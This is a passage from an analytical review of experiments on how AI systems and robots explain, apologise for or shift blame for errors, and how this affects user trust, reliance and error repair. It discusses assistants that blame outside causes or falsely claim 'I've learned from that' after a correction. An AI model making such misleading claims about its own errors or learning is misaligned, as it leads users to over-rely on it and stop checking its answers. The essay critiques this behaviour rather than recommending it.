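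Even that contradiction may be weaker than it looks, because the plain version was a ChatGPT window with some human traits. In its comforting form, it called the user "dear friend" and promised to be there always. Participants rated the plain version 3.98 out of 7 for human likeness, modestly below the human-looking doctor's 4.71. Kim and Song's machine-like agent, by contrast, called itself an algorithm. If Chen's chat window seemed about as human as Kim and Song's human-like agent, both studies favour self-blame for that kind of agent. This is speculative, because the two studies didn't measure human likeness on the same scale.

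Human likeness may also be a proxy for other traits, such as how much control the machine seems to have. Mahmood and colleagues cite a study of failures by human-robot teams in which people blamed a robot as much as they blamed a human if it seemed autonomous, but only about as much as they blamed the environment if it didn't. Users may therefore accept an excuse that blames something external when the machine seems to have had no choice, but find the same excuse evasive when the machine seems autonomous.

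Another possibility is that human likeness makes people more receptive to any attempt to repair trust. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, both apologies and denials worked better on people who credited the robot with more conscious experience. If people simply applied human standards to machines they see as human, they would probably punish denials of incompetence, as the students did with the accountant. The finding fits better with the idea that people have to see some kind of mind in a robot before its words affect them much.

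A system's appearance may affect how users react to an error before it gives any explanation. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) propose that minor errors seem more normal in a human-like chat agent because people expect humans to err, so users make less effort to find the cause and react less negatively. Two experiments generally supported this. In *Anger Against the Algorithm?* (2024), an experiment with 210 participants, people who saw an AI as more human also thought it more reliable and felt less anger and frustration after an error.

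Both papers treat these effects as benefits, which they are for customer satisfaction, but they could hinder correction. An owner who regards a wrong tax date as a normal slip may never ask why it happened or learn that the assistant had interpreted the question as being about a personal return. Seeing the assistant as more reliable would also discourage the owner from checking the next date, although a friendlier appearance doesn't make its dates more accurate.

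### Whether people believe the excuse

When an AI blames something outside itself for an error, the explanation can change what people think caused the error only if they believe it. Chen and colleagues asked participants whether the AI had caused the failure by retrieving inaccurate information. Those who had read the self-blaming version mostly agreed, averaging 6.29 out of 7. Those who had read that the user gave too little information averaged 3.54, close to the middle of the scale, and their answers varied widely. Many of them evidently still suspected the AI. The experimenters correctly concluded from the gap between the groups that their manipulation had worked, but it worked much better for self-blame.

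People may start out inclined to blame the system. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the plan for an experiment with programmers, starts from correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by the actor's traits and overlook the situation. It cites a study in which employees blamed 74% of critical incidents at the computer on failures of the software or similar advisers.

Its own example is a coding assistant that has to work with a data file it can't see. The assistant guesses the most likely column names, but they don't exist. The programmer may conclude that the model is poor, even though any good model would have had to guess. If the assistant says "I couldn't see your file", that is true, and the programmer learns exactly what to supply. But a programmer who takes it for an excuse may never supply the file. Users would have good reason to react this way if a system regularly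 blamed missing context when none was missing.

How believable the excuse was could explain some of the differences between the experiments. An abnormal market is a reasonable excuse for bad stock tips, and participants in the weight task had no way of knowing what images the AI had learned from. But in the shopping task, people could see that the assistant had mixed up two meanings of a word. Blaming something outside the system did better where people couldn't check the excuse. However, none of these experiments varied believability, and the five differ in many other ways.

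### Failure type and the rest of the message

The type of failure is a less promising explanation. In the experiments with the accountant, self-blame worked better for failures of competence, and Zhang cites two studies of people and machines that fully or partly supported a similar pattern. But the machines in all five experiments here made errors of competence, so if the type of failure determined the result, self-blame should have worked better in all of them, including the weight task.

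Zhang's three kinds of technical failure don't help either, because they didn't significantly change which repair worked best. They did differ in how much they damaged trust, which was lowest on the integrity scale after logic failures, at 4.35, compared with 4.71 when the robot gave no response. A wrong tax date is a logic failure, since it looks like an answer to the question.

Other researchers have tried to explain the inconsistent results by the circumstances of the failure. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* lists possible explanations from an earlier review, including the timing of the repair and the type and severity of the violation. The paper objects that this approach assumes the inconsistency is unrelated to the repair strategy itself and ignores differences between people. Zhang's results give some support to the second objection, because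 students who were generally more inclined to trust robots gave higher trust ratings in most of the comparisons. The first objection applies to nearly all the experiments on blame, because the apologies they compare differ in other ways besides where they place the blame.

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six components of an apology. Moving the blame from the engineers to the assistant changes two of them, the explanation of the cause and the acknowledgement of responsibility. It may also change the impression of regret, since "I confused the items" can easily sound contrite and "the engineers made an error" can easily sound like a complaint. Regret could explain much of the effect of moving the blame, because it was crucial in the shooter-style experiment that separated it from explanation.

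Promises pose a similar problem. An apology that accepts blame often suggests that the speaker will do better, as the word "yet" did in the weight task, and a listener may respond to that suggestion more than to the blame. The suggestion may also backfire. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. The prospect of improvement is a matter of stability, so only experiments that vary stability on its own can show whether people respond to that prospect or to the blame.

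A cleaner test of blame would vary only the blame. The tax assistant could tell some owners "I'm sorry. I didn't ask which return you meant" and others "I'm sorry. The question didn't say which return you meant." Both replies apologize, identify the same gap and suggest the same remedy. The experimenter could then record how many owners reword the question, how many check the new date, and how many leave.

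### When renewed reliance is worth having

The weight experiment measured how far people moved towards the AI's advice after the apology. Moving further is an improvement only if the advice is good enough. Suppose you think someone weighs 70 kg, but they actually weigh 74 kg. A good estimate from the AI would be 76 kg and a bad one would be 90 kg. Suppose also a convincing excuse doubles your weight of advice from 0.3 to 0.6.

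| AI's estimate | Your final estimate at 0.3 | Your final estimate at 0.6 | Effect of relying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 kg (good) | 71.8 kg, off by 2.2 | 73.6 kg, off by 0.4 | Error shrinks by 1.8 kg |
| 90 kg (bad) | 76 kg, off by 2 | 82 kg, off by 8 | Error grows by 6 kg |

If *p* is the share of bad estimates, relying more on the AI reduces your average error only when 1.8(1 − *p*) is greater than 6*p*, or when *p* is below about 23%. These numbers are invented, but the excuse wouldn't change *p* with any other numbers either, so it can make you rely more on an AI whether or not its estimates are good enough to justify it.

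OwnYourAI treats people's reluctance to follow an AI that has erred as a harmful bias, and sometimes it is. If the AI is accurate and its one large error was a fluke, people who stop listening to it will make worse estimates, and an apology that brings them back helps them. The same apology harms them if the error was a sign that the AI would make more. Weight of advice can't distinguish these cases. To find out which apology helped people most, experimenters would need to compare final estimates with the true weights, separately for good and bad advice.

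## Experiments on whether the cause is presented as fixed or able to change

Blaming something outside the system restored some reliance in the weight-estimation task, but the AI's wording also hinted at whether the system would improve. Other experimenters have focused on the prospect of improvement. Some gave people a lasting cause for errors or told them whether AI can improve, while others showed them a system getting better or announced an update.

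*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports the oldest of these experiments, which gave people a fixed reason for an automated aid's errors. The result fits poorly with attribution theory. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided with the aid's help whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier.

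At first the students trusted the aid. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had received an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't warrant them.

A reason why an aid *might* err is a lasting cause, because it also applies to later slides. For example, an aid that searches for human shapes could mistake a tree's shadow for a soldier, and will keep doing so as long as it searches that way. By Weiner's law, learning of such a cause should have made the students rely on the aid less, but they relied on it more.

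Weiner's law may still hold, because the students who got no explanation had to guess the cause. Someone who sees an aid miss an obvious soldier and doesn't know why may conclude that it is broken, while someone who knows about the shadows can conclude that it fails only on certain slides. If the students reasoned this way, the explanation raised reliance by making the problem seem more limited, even though the cause was just as permanent. It is also possible that any sensible reason makes errors seem normal.

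Neither possibility justifies the extra reliance, because users can know why an aid makes errors without knowing how often it makes them. An aid that mistakes shadows for soldiers could be right on 95% of slides or on 55%.

### Beliefs about whether AI can improve

Kim and Song had explained their 2021 result by whether people expected AI to adapt. In *I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023), they manipulated that expectation. They assigned 150 people to either an "incremental" view of AI, in which its ability can grow, or an "entity" view, in which its ability is fixed. Each person made 40 decisions in a stock market game, each with a recommendation from an AI agent. The agent made an error and then apologised, blaming either itself or something external.

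Trust fell less among people with the incremental view. It also fell less when the agent blamed something external. But trust recovered most among people with the entity view who heard the agent blame something external.

Attribution theory explains part of this. If people think AI can improve, an internal fault may seem as temporary to them as an external one, so where the agent puts the blame should matter less. External blame should therefore help most with people who think AI is fixed, and it did. The theory doesn't explain why their trust recovered more than that of people who thought AI could improve and heard the same excuse, since neither group had much reason to think the cause would last.

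The difference may be partly because trust had fallen further among people with the entity view, so they had more of it to regain. Suppose trust drops from 5 to 3 in one group and from 5 to 4 in another, and both then recover to the same level, 4.5. The first group has regained three times as much trust as the second.

Users could also be more likely to object to an error if they believe AI can improve. Any owner might tell the assistant that April 15 was wrong to get the right date now, but an owner who thinks it can learn also has the hope of better dates later. Kim and Song measured trust, so whether people behave this way is still a guess.

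### Watching a system improve

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) let people see an adviser's errors shrink. In their experiment, 452 people imagined managing a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. They knew the average was 5,000 and had clues such as the day of the week and recent sales.

Everyone did eight practice rounds before a ninth estimate that affected their pay. Some people practised alone and saw the adviser's estimate only in the ninth round. The others saw the adviser's estimate and then the true number in every practice round. The adviser was either "Prediction Software" or an "Industry Expert", and its estimates either improved with practice or didn't. The improving adviser was off by 12% in the first round, which is 600 calls on an average day, and by 4.5% in the eighth, which is 225. The adviser that didn't improve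 was off by about 5.5% on average and also finished at 4.5%.

Berger and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice in the ninth round:

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen, not improving | Seen, improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

People who had watched the software err without improving gave its advice little more than half the weight that newcomers did. Improvement offset most of that loss, even though the improving software had made larger errors overall (6.3% on average). Improvement didn't help the human expert, perhaps because people already assume that humans learn. According to Berger and colleagues, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought algorithms were better at avoiding obvious mistakes but strongly believed that humans were better at learning from mistakes. Reich and colleagues also discuss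 this belief, and the call-centre result suggests that people will give it up when they see contrary evidence.

The extra reliance was also reasonable. Both versions of the software were equally accurate in the last practice round, and a falling error is some reason to expect another good estimate. Participants could also check the improvement themselves, because they saw the true number after every round. But the software never explained an error or claimed to be learning, so the experiment supports showing people improvement but provides little evidence about the effect of telling them about it.

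Improvement doesn't always make an AI more attractive, though. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) asked people how strongly they would recommend a human or an AI for a job, usually as a tattoo designer. Some candidates had performed steadily, while others had started lower and improved to the same level. In total, 905 people took part, including those in a pilot study.

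In three experiments that asked for recommendations, people's preference for humans over AI was smaller when the candidates had improved. The pooled difference was 0.79 points on a ten-point scale. But a preference for humans can shrink because people think better of the AI or because they think worse of the human. The published estimates allow a rough calculation of how much each candidate gained or lost by having improved instead of having been good all along:

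| Experiment | Evidence of performance | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photographs of tattoos | −0.95 | −1.29 |
| 2 | Graphs | +0.88 | +0.19 |
| 4 | Photographs or graphs | +0.43 | −0.75 |

Improvement clearly helped the AI only in Experiment 2, which also covered sales, law and logistics. In Experiment 1 it lowered the AI's rating, and the gap between the AI and the human narrowed slightly because the human's rating fell further. Milczarski and colleagues suggest that people may value consistency in tattoo design because tattoos are permanent. A photograph of a bad tattoo is a vivid reminder that someone was left with a mistake the designer learned from. Users might react the same way to an assistant that has improved at tax dates by getting some wrong.

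In Experiment 3, 52 people rated whether good performance came from innate talent or learned skill, on a scale where 10 meant learned skill. They gave improving performers 7.74 and steady ones 5.45. Milczarski and colleagues infer that people are open to the idea of AI systems developing over time. This inference goes beyond the experiment, because the instructions described all the performers as human.

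### Announcing an update

A system can also tell users that its developers have changed it. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared this message with an apology, a denial, a promise and silence. Half of their 300 participants judged the names an AI gave to shapes, and the other half judged the names it gave to animals. Some items were familiar, such as rectangles and cats. Others were obscure or invented, such as the ptarmigan and the "pyrangle", so that people couldn't tell whether the AI was right.

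The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Between the second and third phases, it gave one of the four messages or none. In each message, the AI first acknowledged that trust had fallen and ended by saying it hoped people could trust it again. Between these two statements, it committed to behaving better in the promise and reported a technical improvement in the update message.

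Average trust on a 7-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. After the third phase, people who had read the update message trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had read nothing, which is roughly the size of the original fall. They also trusted it more than they had in the first phase, when it had been just as accurate. People who had read the promise trusted the AI no more than people who had read nothing.

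Both messages are about future performance, but a promise requires people to believe that the AI can change itself. One participant who read the promise said, "I assumed it was doing its best already." Another said that "just because it said it would do better didn't mean that it would". The update message doesn't require that belief, because someone who thinks an AI can't learn from its mistakes can still believe that engineers have replaced it with a better one.

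Pareek and colleagues also suggest that the message worked by shifting blame to external factors such as a faulty algorithm or bad training data. But most people would probably regard the algorithm as part of the AI. A change in stability fits better, because the message implies that the cause was inside the system and is now gone. The experimenters also added a six-second pause after the message to make the update more convincing, which may have contributed to the effect.

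The AI did become more accurate after the message, which makes the result look better than it might in other settings. The experiment had no condition in which the AI announced an update but kept making the same errors. People would soon have noticed this with familiar items, but they might not have with obscure ones, where they most need help.

A fuller explanation might give people something to check or supply, which announcing an update does not. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) tried one in a simulation of investment advice. Their second study had 294 participants in South Korea who had invested in funds. The adviser, either a human or an AI, gave good advice in the first round. In the second, some participants got bad advice and saw their fund lose money. Half of them then read an explanation of the causes of the loss (including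 a decline in biotech shares), the adviser's limitations, and how to interpret later recommendations.

| Group | Trust after first round | Trust after third round |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |

Han and Ko conclude that the explanation repaired trust, because trust rose more steeply from the second round to the third among people who read it. But the two groups that got bad advice had nearly equal trust at the start and again at the end, so the rise could be steeper in one group only if its trust had fallen further in the second round. In the procedure Han and Ko describe, people gave their second-round ratings before they read the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused that larger drop. The final ratings are a fairer comparison, and they differ by 0.02 points.

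Trust also rose by 0.28 points among people who never got bad advice, so some of the recovery would probably have happened without any explanation. The explanation might still have taught people something useful, such as not to put all their money into one sector. Han and Ko asked about trust, satisfaction and willingness to keep using the adviser, but these questions don't measure what people learned.

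### When the error happens again

A system that blames a temporary cause, or promises to do better, makes a prediction that later errors can contradict. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the assistant's wrong date came from a misunderstanding that they have now cleared up. If so, the owner expects it to get 2% of dates wrong, and otherwise 10%. Another wrong date is five times as likely if the problem remains, so each one divides the odds in favour of the explanation by five:

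| Further wrong dates | Odds that the problem has gone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.36 to 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.072 to 1 | 7% |

The calculation leaves out the correct answers between errors, each of which restores a little confidence. Even so, a sensible owner should put little trust in the same explanation by the third repetition.

People in experiments follow this pattern less neatly than one might expect. In Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude*, 100 people checked boxes that a virtual robot fetched in a warehouse. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts. Depending on the group, it apologised, denied the error, explained it, promised to improve or stayed silent. Its response was the same after every error, so people in the promise group heard "I'll do better next time and get the right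 box" three times and saw the robot break that promise twice.

Esterwood and Robert expected the messages to work best after the first error and then become less effective. The type of message made no significant difference to the average loss of trust after any of the three errors. Promises reduced the loss of trust after the second error among people who already liked the idea of working with robots, but this was the only clear effect, and it had disappeared by the third error. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects, so it is weak evidence that repetition makes no difference.

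It is even weaker evidence about explanations, because the robot's explanation, "I see, that was the wrong serial number", described the error without giving a cause. People who heard it did not learn whether the robot had misread the label, received the wrong list or gone to the wrong shelf, so they had no basis for judging whether the error would recur.

A larger experiment by Esterwood and Robert (2023), *Three Strikes and you are out!*, again compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises over repeated errors. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. People came to see the robot as well-meaning again, but their view of its integrity and ability didn't recover, and ability is what matters when a user decides whether to check the next box.

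Esterwood and Robert worry that people may give up on a robot too soon. In *Robot*, a University of Michigan press release about the experiment, Esterwood points out that a robot that has adapted after a mistake may never get the chance to do better. Robert adds that workers may try to work around it and perform worse themselves as a result. This is a real loss when the robot has improved. But people are right to be wary when it hasn't, as in the warehouse experiment, where the robot failed on every third box until the end.

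### Narrow and general limits

An explanation that describes a fixed limit can refer to a particular kind of case ("I misread images with shadows") or to errors in general ("I make mistakes"). None of these experiments compares the two. Han and Ko, who combined causes, limits and advice in one explanation, call for systematic comparisons of different types of explanation.

Some evidence suggests that when nobody tells people the scope of an error, they assume it extends to other items. Pareek and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar item right after it had misidentified a familiar one. In the shape task, the odds of accepting the name were 1.62 times as high after a correct identification as after a wrong one. For instance, if half of people accepted the AI's next answer after seeing it call a rectangle a triangle, about 62% would accept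 it after seeing it get the rectangle right.

People therefore treated a mistake about rectangles as information about pyrangles. As Pareek and colleagues point out, that works only if the AI is about equally accurate on both. A narrow explanation could discourage people from generalising when it isn't justified, but it could also reassure them too much about everything it leaves out.

In a made-up version of the soldier task that illustrates both effects, you are right on 75% of slides when you work alone, and a quarter of the slides contain shadows that look like people. With a general warning, you can't tell which slides are risky, so you either follow the aid on every slide or ignore it. If the warning is specifically about shadows, you can follow the aid on slides without them and use your own judgement on the rest.

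| How accurate the aid really is | Ignore it | Always follow it | Follow it except on shadowed slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on shadowed slides, 90% on clear ones | 75% | 80% | 86% |
| 80% on both | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| 65% on both | 75% | 65% | 68% |

If the narrow warning is true, it raises your accuracy by 6 points over always following the aid. If it is false but the aid is good, you lose about 1 point by ignoring the aid on shadowed slides. A false warning does more harm when the aid is poor. You would do best to ignore such an aid completely, but if you believe the warning about shadows, you trust the aid on three-quarters of the slides, and your accuracy falls from 75% to 68%. Something like this could explain why Dzindolet and colleagues found that giving people a reason for an aid's errors increased their reliance on it, even when that reliance wasn't warranted.

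Stating a narrow limit also doesn't help if the user can't recognise the cases it covers. Anyone can see a shadow, and a shopper can probably recognise a word with two meanings, like the "bow" that the voice assistant got wrong. A warning about "ambiguous questions" is less helpful, because the owner who asked about "my taxes" didn't realise the question was ambiguous.

### Claims to have learned

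The participants in the call-centre experiment saw the software's errors shrink, and those who read the update message then saw the AI's accuracy recover. Someone who corrects a chat assistant often sees only its reply, such as "Thank you, I've learned from that."

This can be misleading because a correction normally changes only the text a language model receives, which includes the conversation so far. The model's reply also depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and a correction normally leaves those unchanged. When the owner writes "it's an S corporation", the next answer can improve because the model now has that sentence, but a new conversation starts without it. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, which helps if the product saves the right note and retrieves it at the right time.

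The same reassuring tone can therefore accompany claims that mean quite different things:

| What the assistant might say | What would make it true | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll take that into account" | The correction is in the current conversation and the model uses it | When the conversation ends, or sooner if the model loses track of it |
| "I'll remember that" | The product saves a note and retrieves it later | When the note is missing, out of date or not retrieved |
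| "I've been updated" | The developer has changed the model in a way that fixes this kind of error | When a later change brings the error back |

An owner who corrects the assistant in January and believes that it has learned may stop checking its dates. When the owner asks again in March, in a new conversation, when "my taxes" are due, the assistant may well answer April 15 again, even if its corrected answer in January was accurate. The harm comes from treating a temporary correction as a lasting one, while the usual complaint is the opposite, that people stop trusting machines too quickly.

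If the owner tests the claim by asking the same question in several new conversations, right answers are weak evidence for it. An assistant that has learned nothing and still gets the question wrong 10% of the time would have to give 29 right answers in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. People in the call-centre experiment needed only eight rounds because each error had a size and they could watch it shrink. A tax date is either right or wrong, so the owner can't see gradual improvement, and looking up the date is much quicker than testing the assistant.

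## Experiments on whether an explanation helps people repair the error

A few experimenters have asked people to work out why a system failed and what to do about it, then marked the answers right or wrong, because trust ratings don't measure whether people fixed anything. Much of this work involves robots that stop partway through a household task and need help from whoever is nearby.

### Naming the failed action or the reason for it

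Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, showed 45 people videos of a simulated robot that picks up household objects and puts them down elsewhere. After three successful runs, everyone watched twelve failures. For each one, they said which action had failed and chose a remedy. One group got no explanation, another read a sentence naming the failed action, and another read that sentence with a reason added. The experiment covered six faults:

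| Fault | Failed action | Reason added |
|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | "Could not move its arm to the desired object" | It is "too far away" |
| Object crowded by others | The same sentence | It is "too close to other objects" |
| Object missing | "Could not detect the desired object" | It is "not present where the robot is looking" |
| Object hidden | Almost the same sentence | It is "occluded" |
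| Robot lost | "Could not navigate to the desired object" | "The robot is lost" |
| Motor fault | The same sentence | The motors "are malfunctioning" |

An explanation helped people identify the failed action whether it named only the action or also gave the reason. But people who read the reason chose the right remedy significantly more often than people who read only the action.

The table suggests that this is because each action sentence fits two faults that need different remedies. If the milk is out of reach, someone has to bring it closer, and if other objects crowd it, someone has to clear them away. A person who knew the six possible faults but couldn't see the robot would have a one-in-six chance of guessing the right one. Naming the action would raise that to one in two, and giving the reason would identify the fault. The participants could see the robot, so their odds were different,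 but after reading the action sentence they still had to work out from the video which of the two faults had occurred.

Each explanation made people more confident that they had identified the failed action, with no significant difference between the two. People can evidently feel sure about what went wrong without knowing how to fix it.

In a larger experiment, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, also tested the effect of mentioning the last thing the robot had done successfully. When an object was hidden, the five groups got these explanations:

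- No explanation.
- The action: "Robot could not find the object."
- The action and the reason: "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view."
- The action and the history: the robot had finished scanning its location but couldn't find the object.
- The action, the reason and the history together.

Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with their group's explanation. Das and colleagues excluded ten people who had got everything right without help, which left 70. They measured improvement with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (how often people were right when they named a given cause) and recall *R* (how many cases of that cause they caught):

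F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect score is 1. People who read the reason improved more at identifying causes than people who got a different explanation or none. They also improved more at choosing remedies than people who got no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people who read a sentence naming the action. The evidence that reasons lead to better remedies than action sentences therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment. In the 2021 experiment, everyone saw their score after each answer, so people who didn't read the reason may have learned some remedies by trial and error.

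The evidence for including the history is weaker. People who read it did better than people who got no explanation. But they had also read about the failed action and, in one group, why it failed, so any of this information could have helped them.

The fullest explanation was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the video. It improved people's choice of remedy for these faults compared with no explanation. The causes of a chatbot's errors are also hidden, which is some reason to expect a true explanation to help with those errors too.

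Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write the fullest explanation from the robot's own data. In a test with 41 people, they found no significant difference between its explanations and scripted ones. The ten versions of the network they trained produced exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time on average, and tended to confuse "too far away" with "too close to others", which a helper needs to tell apart. Das and colleagues used the best version in the test and didn't score wrong explanations separately, so the result doesn't show whether people noticed when a reason was false.

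### Helping a real robot

Choosing a remedy for a simulated robot is easier than carrying one out. In Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 55 people worked with a real robot to move 16 objects from baskets to a shelf over four rounds. The experimenters arranged for the robot to fail with nine of the objects, because it couldn't pick them up, carry them or place them. It shook its head, explained the failure and asked for help. When it couldn't place an object, it used one of these messages:

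| Level of detail | Explanation | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "I can't place the object" | "Place it for me" |
| Medium | Adds "because the destination is out of my arm's reach" | "Can you place the object for me?" |
| High | Also says that the robot can carry the object | Asks the person to use "the shelf location that is out of my reach" |

The level of detail in the robot's explanation made no difference when the remedy was obvious. In the last two rounds, every participant managed to hand the robot an object it couldn't pick up, whatever it had told them.

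Placing was harder. In the first round, 2 of the 11 people who heard the low-detail message put the object in the right place, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the high-detail one. Khanna and colleagues think many people understood that the robot couldn't place the object and did what it asked, but put the object on the upper shelf when it belonged on the lower one.

Some groups heard the same level of detail throughout, while others heard less as the rounds went on. The paper's text and table seem to disagree about whether one of these groups did better in the third round or the fourth, so the figures here combine the two rounds:

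| Detail in rounds 1 to 4 | Objects placed correctly in rounds 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Medium throughout | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| High throughout | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| High, medium, low, none | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| High, then low | 11 of 22 (50%) |

People who kept hearing "Place it for me" did no better than in the first round, so practice didn't make up for the vague message. Khanna and colleagues conclude that people who started with full detail and then got less did about as well as people who always got full detail. But each group had 11 people, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups did equally well. The gaps in the table are also large.

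The difference between the medium and high levels is more informative. The medium message already gave the cause, yet most people who heard it still put the object in the wrong place. The high-detail message added where the object should go and that the robot could carry it, which people had just watched it do. The location probably accounts for most of the improvement, although the experiment didn't vary it separately.

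More detail didn't always help. When an object was too heavy to carry, 6 of 11 people solved the problem in the first round after the medium message, compared with 9 of 11 after the low one and 32 of 33 after the high one. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can hinder people if it doesn't indicate how to fix the problem. The low and medium groups differed by only three people, though, and everyone in the medium group solved the carrying problems in the last two rounds.

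After the first round, people's satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly by level of detail, even though those who heard the most detail were more than three times as likely to place the object correctly as those who heard the least.

### Chat agents that misread a request

A chat agent can fail without the user noticing, unlike a robot that is visibly standing still in a kitchen. Researchers distinguish between non-understanding, in which the agent can't interpret the user's request, and misunderstanding, in which it interprets the request incorrectly. After a non-understanding, the agent usually asks the user to try again. After a misunderstanding, it may answer the wrong question without any sign of an error, as the tax assistant did when it gave the deadline for a personal return.

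Both errors can begin when a chatbot is unsure what the user wants. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a common kind of chatbot that scores each message against a list of requests it can handle. If no request scores above a set threshold, the chatbot can say that it may not have understood or go ahead with the highest-scoring request. In the paper's example, a bank customer asks to add a daughter to a credit card, and the highest-scoring request is to add a credit card.

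Ashktorab and colleagues had 203 people compare pairs of scripted dialogues covering eight responses to this kind of error. People generally preferred the chatbot to offer a list of options or explain its interpretation, for instance by highlighting "add" and "card" as the words that had misled it. They liked having something to act on. But the customer's next message was the same whatever the chatbot did, so the experiment couldn't show whether highlighting would help people reword a request. *Troubleshooting Conversations* (2024) also found an effect on people's perceptions, with suggestions making a chatbot seem more accurate and likeable.

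In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people dealt with a customer-service agent in a simulated online shop. The agent either misunderstood them or failed to understand them, then apologised, asked a question, explained its output or offered alternative options. Trust was higher after an apology, an explanation or a set of options than after no repair, but asking a question had no significant effect. Repairs the agent made by itself worked better than those that needed the user's help.

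The question may have done badly because it leaves the hardest part of the diagnosis to customers, who know what they wanted but can't see how the agent interpreted their message. In an illustration from TU Dortmund, the agent asks, "Could you please point out where I made an error?" The explanation in the same illustration lists scores for individual words, such as "Jeans: +0.78" and "Cap: -0.13". A customer whose cap is missing could see that the agent had given more weight to the jeans, and reword the message. Choosing from alternative options takes even less work, if one of them is right.

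Konopka and Wiesche also ran the 261-person experiment mentioned earlier, in which more people kept using the agent after explanations than after apologies or questions. Continued use isn't evidence that people corrected the agent's errors, because customers can keep using an agent that goes on misreading them. The explanations may still have helped people get what they wanted.

Never asking questions could also make correction harder, because the AI can't fix some errors without the user's help. The tax assistant can't know which return the owner meant unless the owner tells it. If it asks "Did you mean your own return or the company's?", the owner can see what was unclear and answer in one word.

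### Seeing why a model erred and correcting it

In interactive machine learning, a user's corrections change the model itself. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, describe an engineer, Alice, who wants her email program to put her colleague Bob's messages about hockey in a sports folder. If she only moves one message to the folder, the move doesn't show whether the reason is Bob or hockey. If the program shows her the words it relies on, she can indicate that "hockey" is the reason. Kulesza and colleagues call this explanatory debugging, because the program explains its prediction and the user corrects the explanation.

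Their prototype estimated how common each word was in messages on a given topic:

word's share of a topic = (times seen + virtual count) / (all words seen + all virtual counts)

The virtual count is normally 1 for every word, so that a word that hasn't appeared in a topic doesn't get a share of zero. Suppose the program has a vocabulary of 100 different words and was trained on 100 words about hockey and 100 about baseball. "Goalie" appeared once, in a message about baseball. The word's share is (1 + 1) / 200, or 1%, for baseball and (0 + 1) / 200, or 0.5%, for hockey, so the program treats "goalie" as evidence of baseball. A user who sees this can drag a bar to raise the virtual count for hockey to, say, 9. The share for hockey becomes 9 / 208, or 4.3%, which is more than four times the share for baseball, so the program now treats "goalie" as evidence of hockey.

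Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a program that had learned from only ten messages. One group saw explanations and could correct both words and labels (the topic assigned to each message). The other group saw no explanations and could correct only labels.

| Average result | Explanations, with word and label corrections | Label corrections only |
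|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per correction | 0.0034 | 0.0016 |
| Final F1 with a limited set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 recalculated with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Each correction by people who saw explanations improved the program about twice as much. These people also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. But the group without explanations labelled almost four times as many messages, so it got the better result when the program could use every word. Explanations are therefore most useful when labels are scarce or slow to produce, such as when someone has one wrong tax date to correct before a deadline.

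The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations, because the group without them also had no way to correct individual words. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied explanations and corrections separately in a similar hockey and baseball task. In the first experiment, 180 participants each reviewed 20 messages sorted by a program that was 76.5% accurate. Half of the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Within each half, some people could correct labels, some could name three words that should count, and some could do neither.

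The experimenters applied the corrections afterwards. Label corrections raised accuracy to 83.6% and word corrections raised it to 86.2%. Seeing explanations of which words the program had used changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points.

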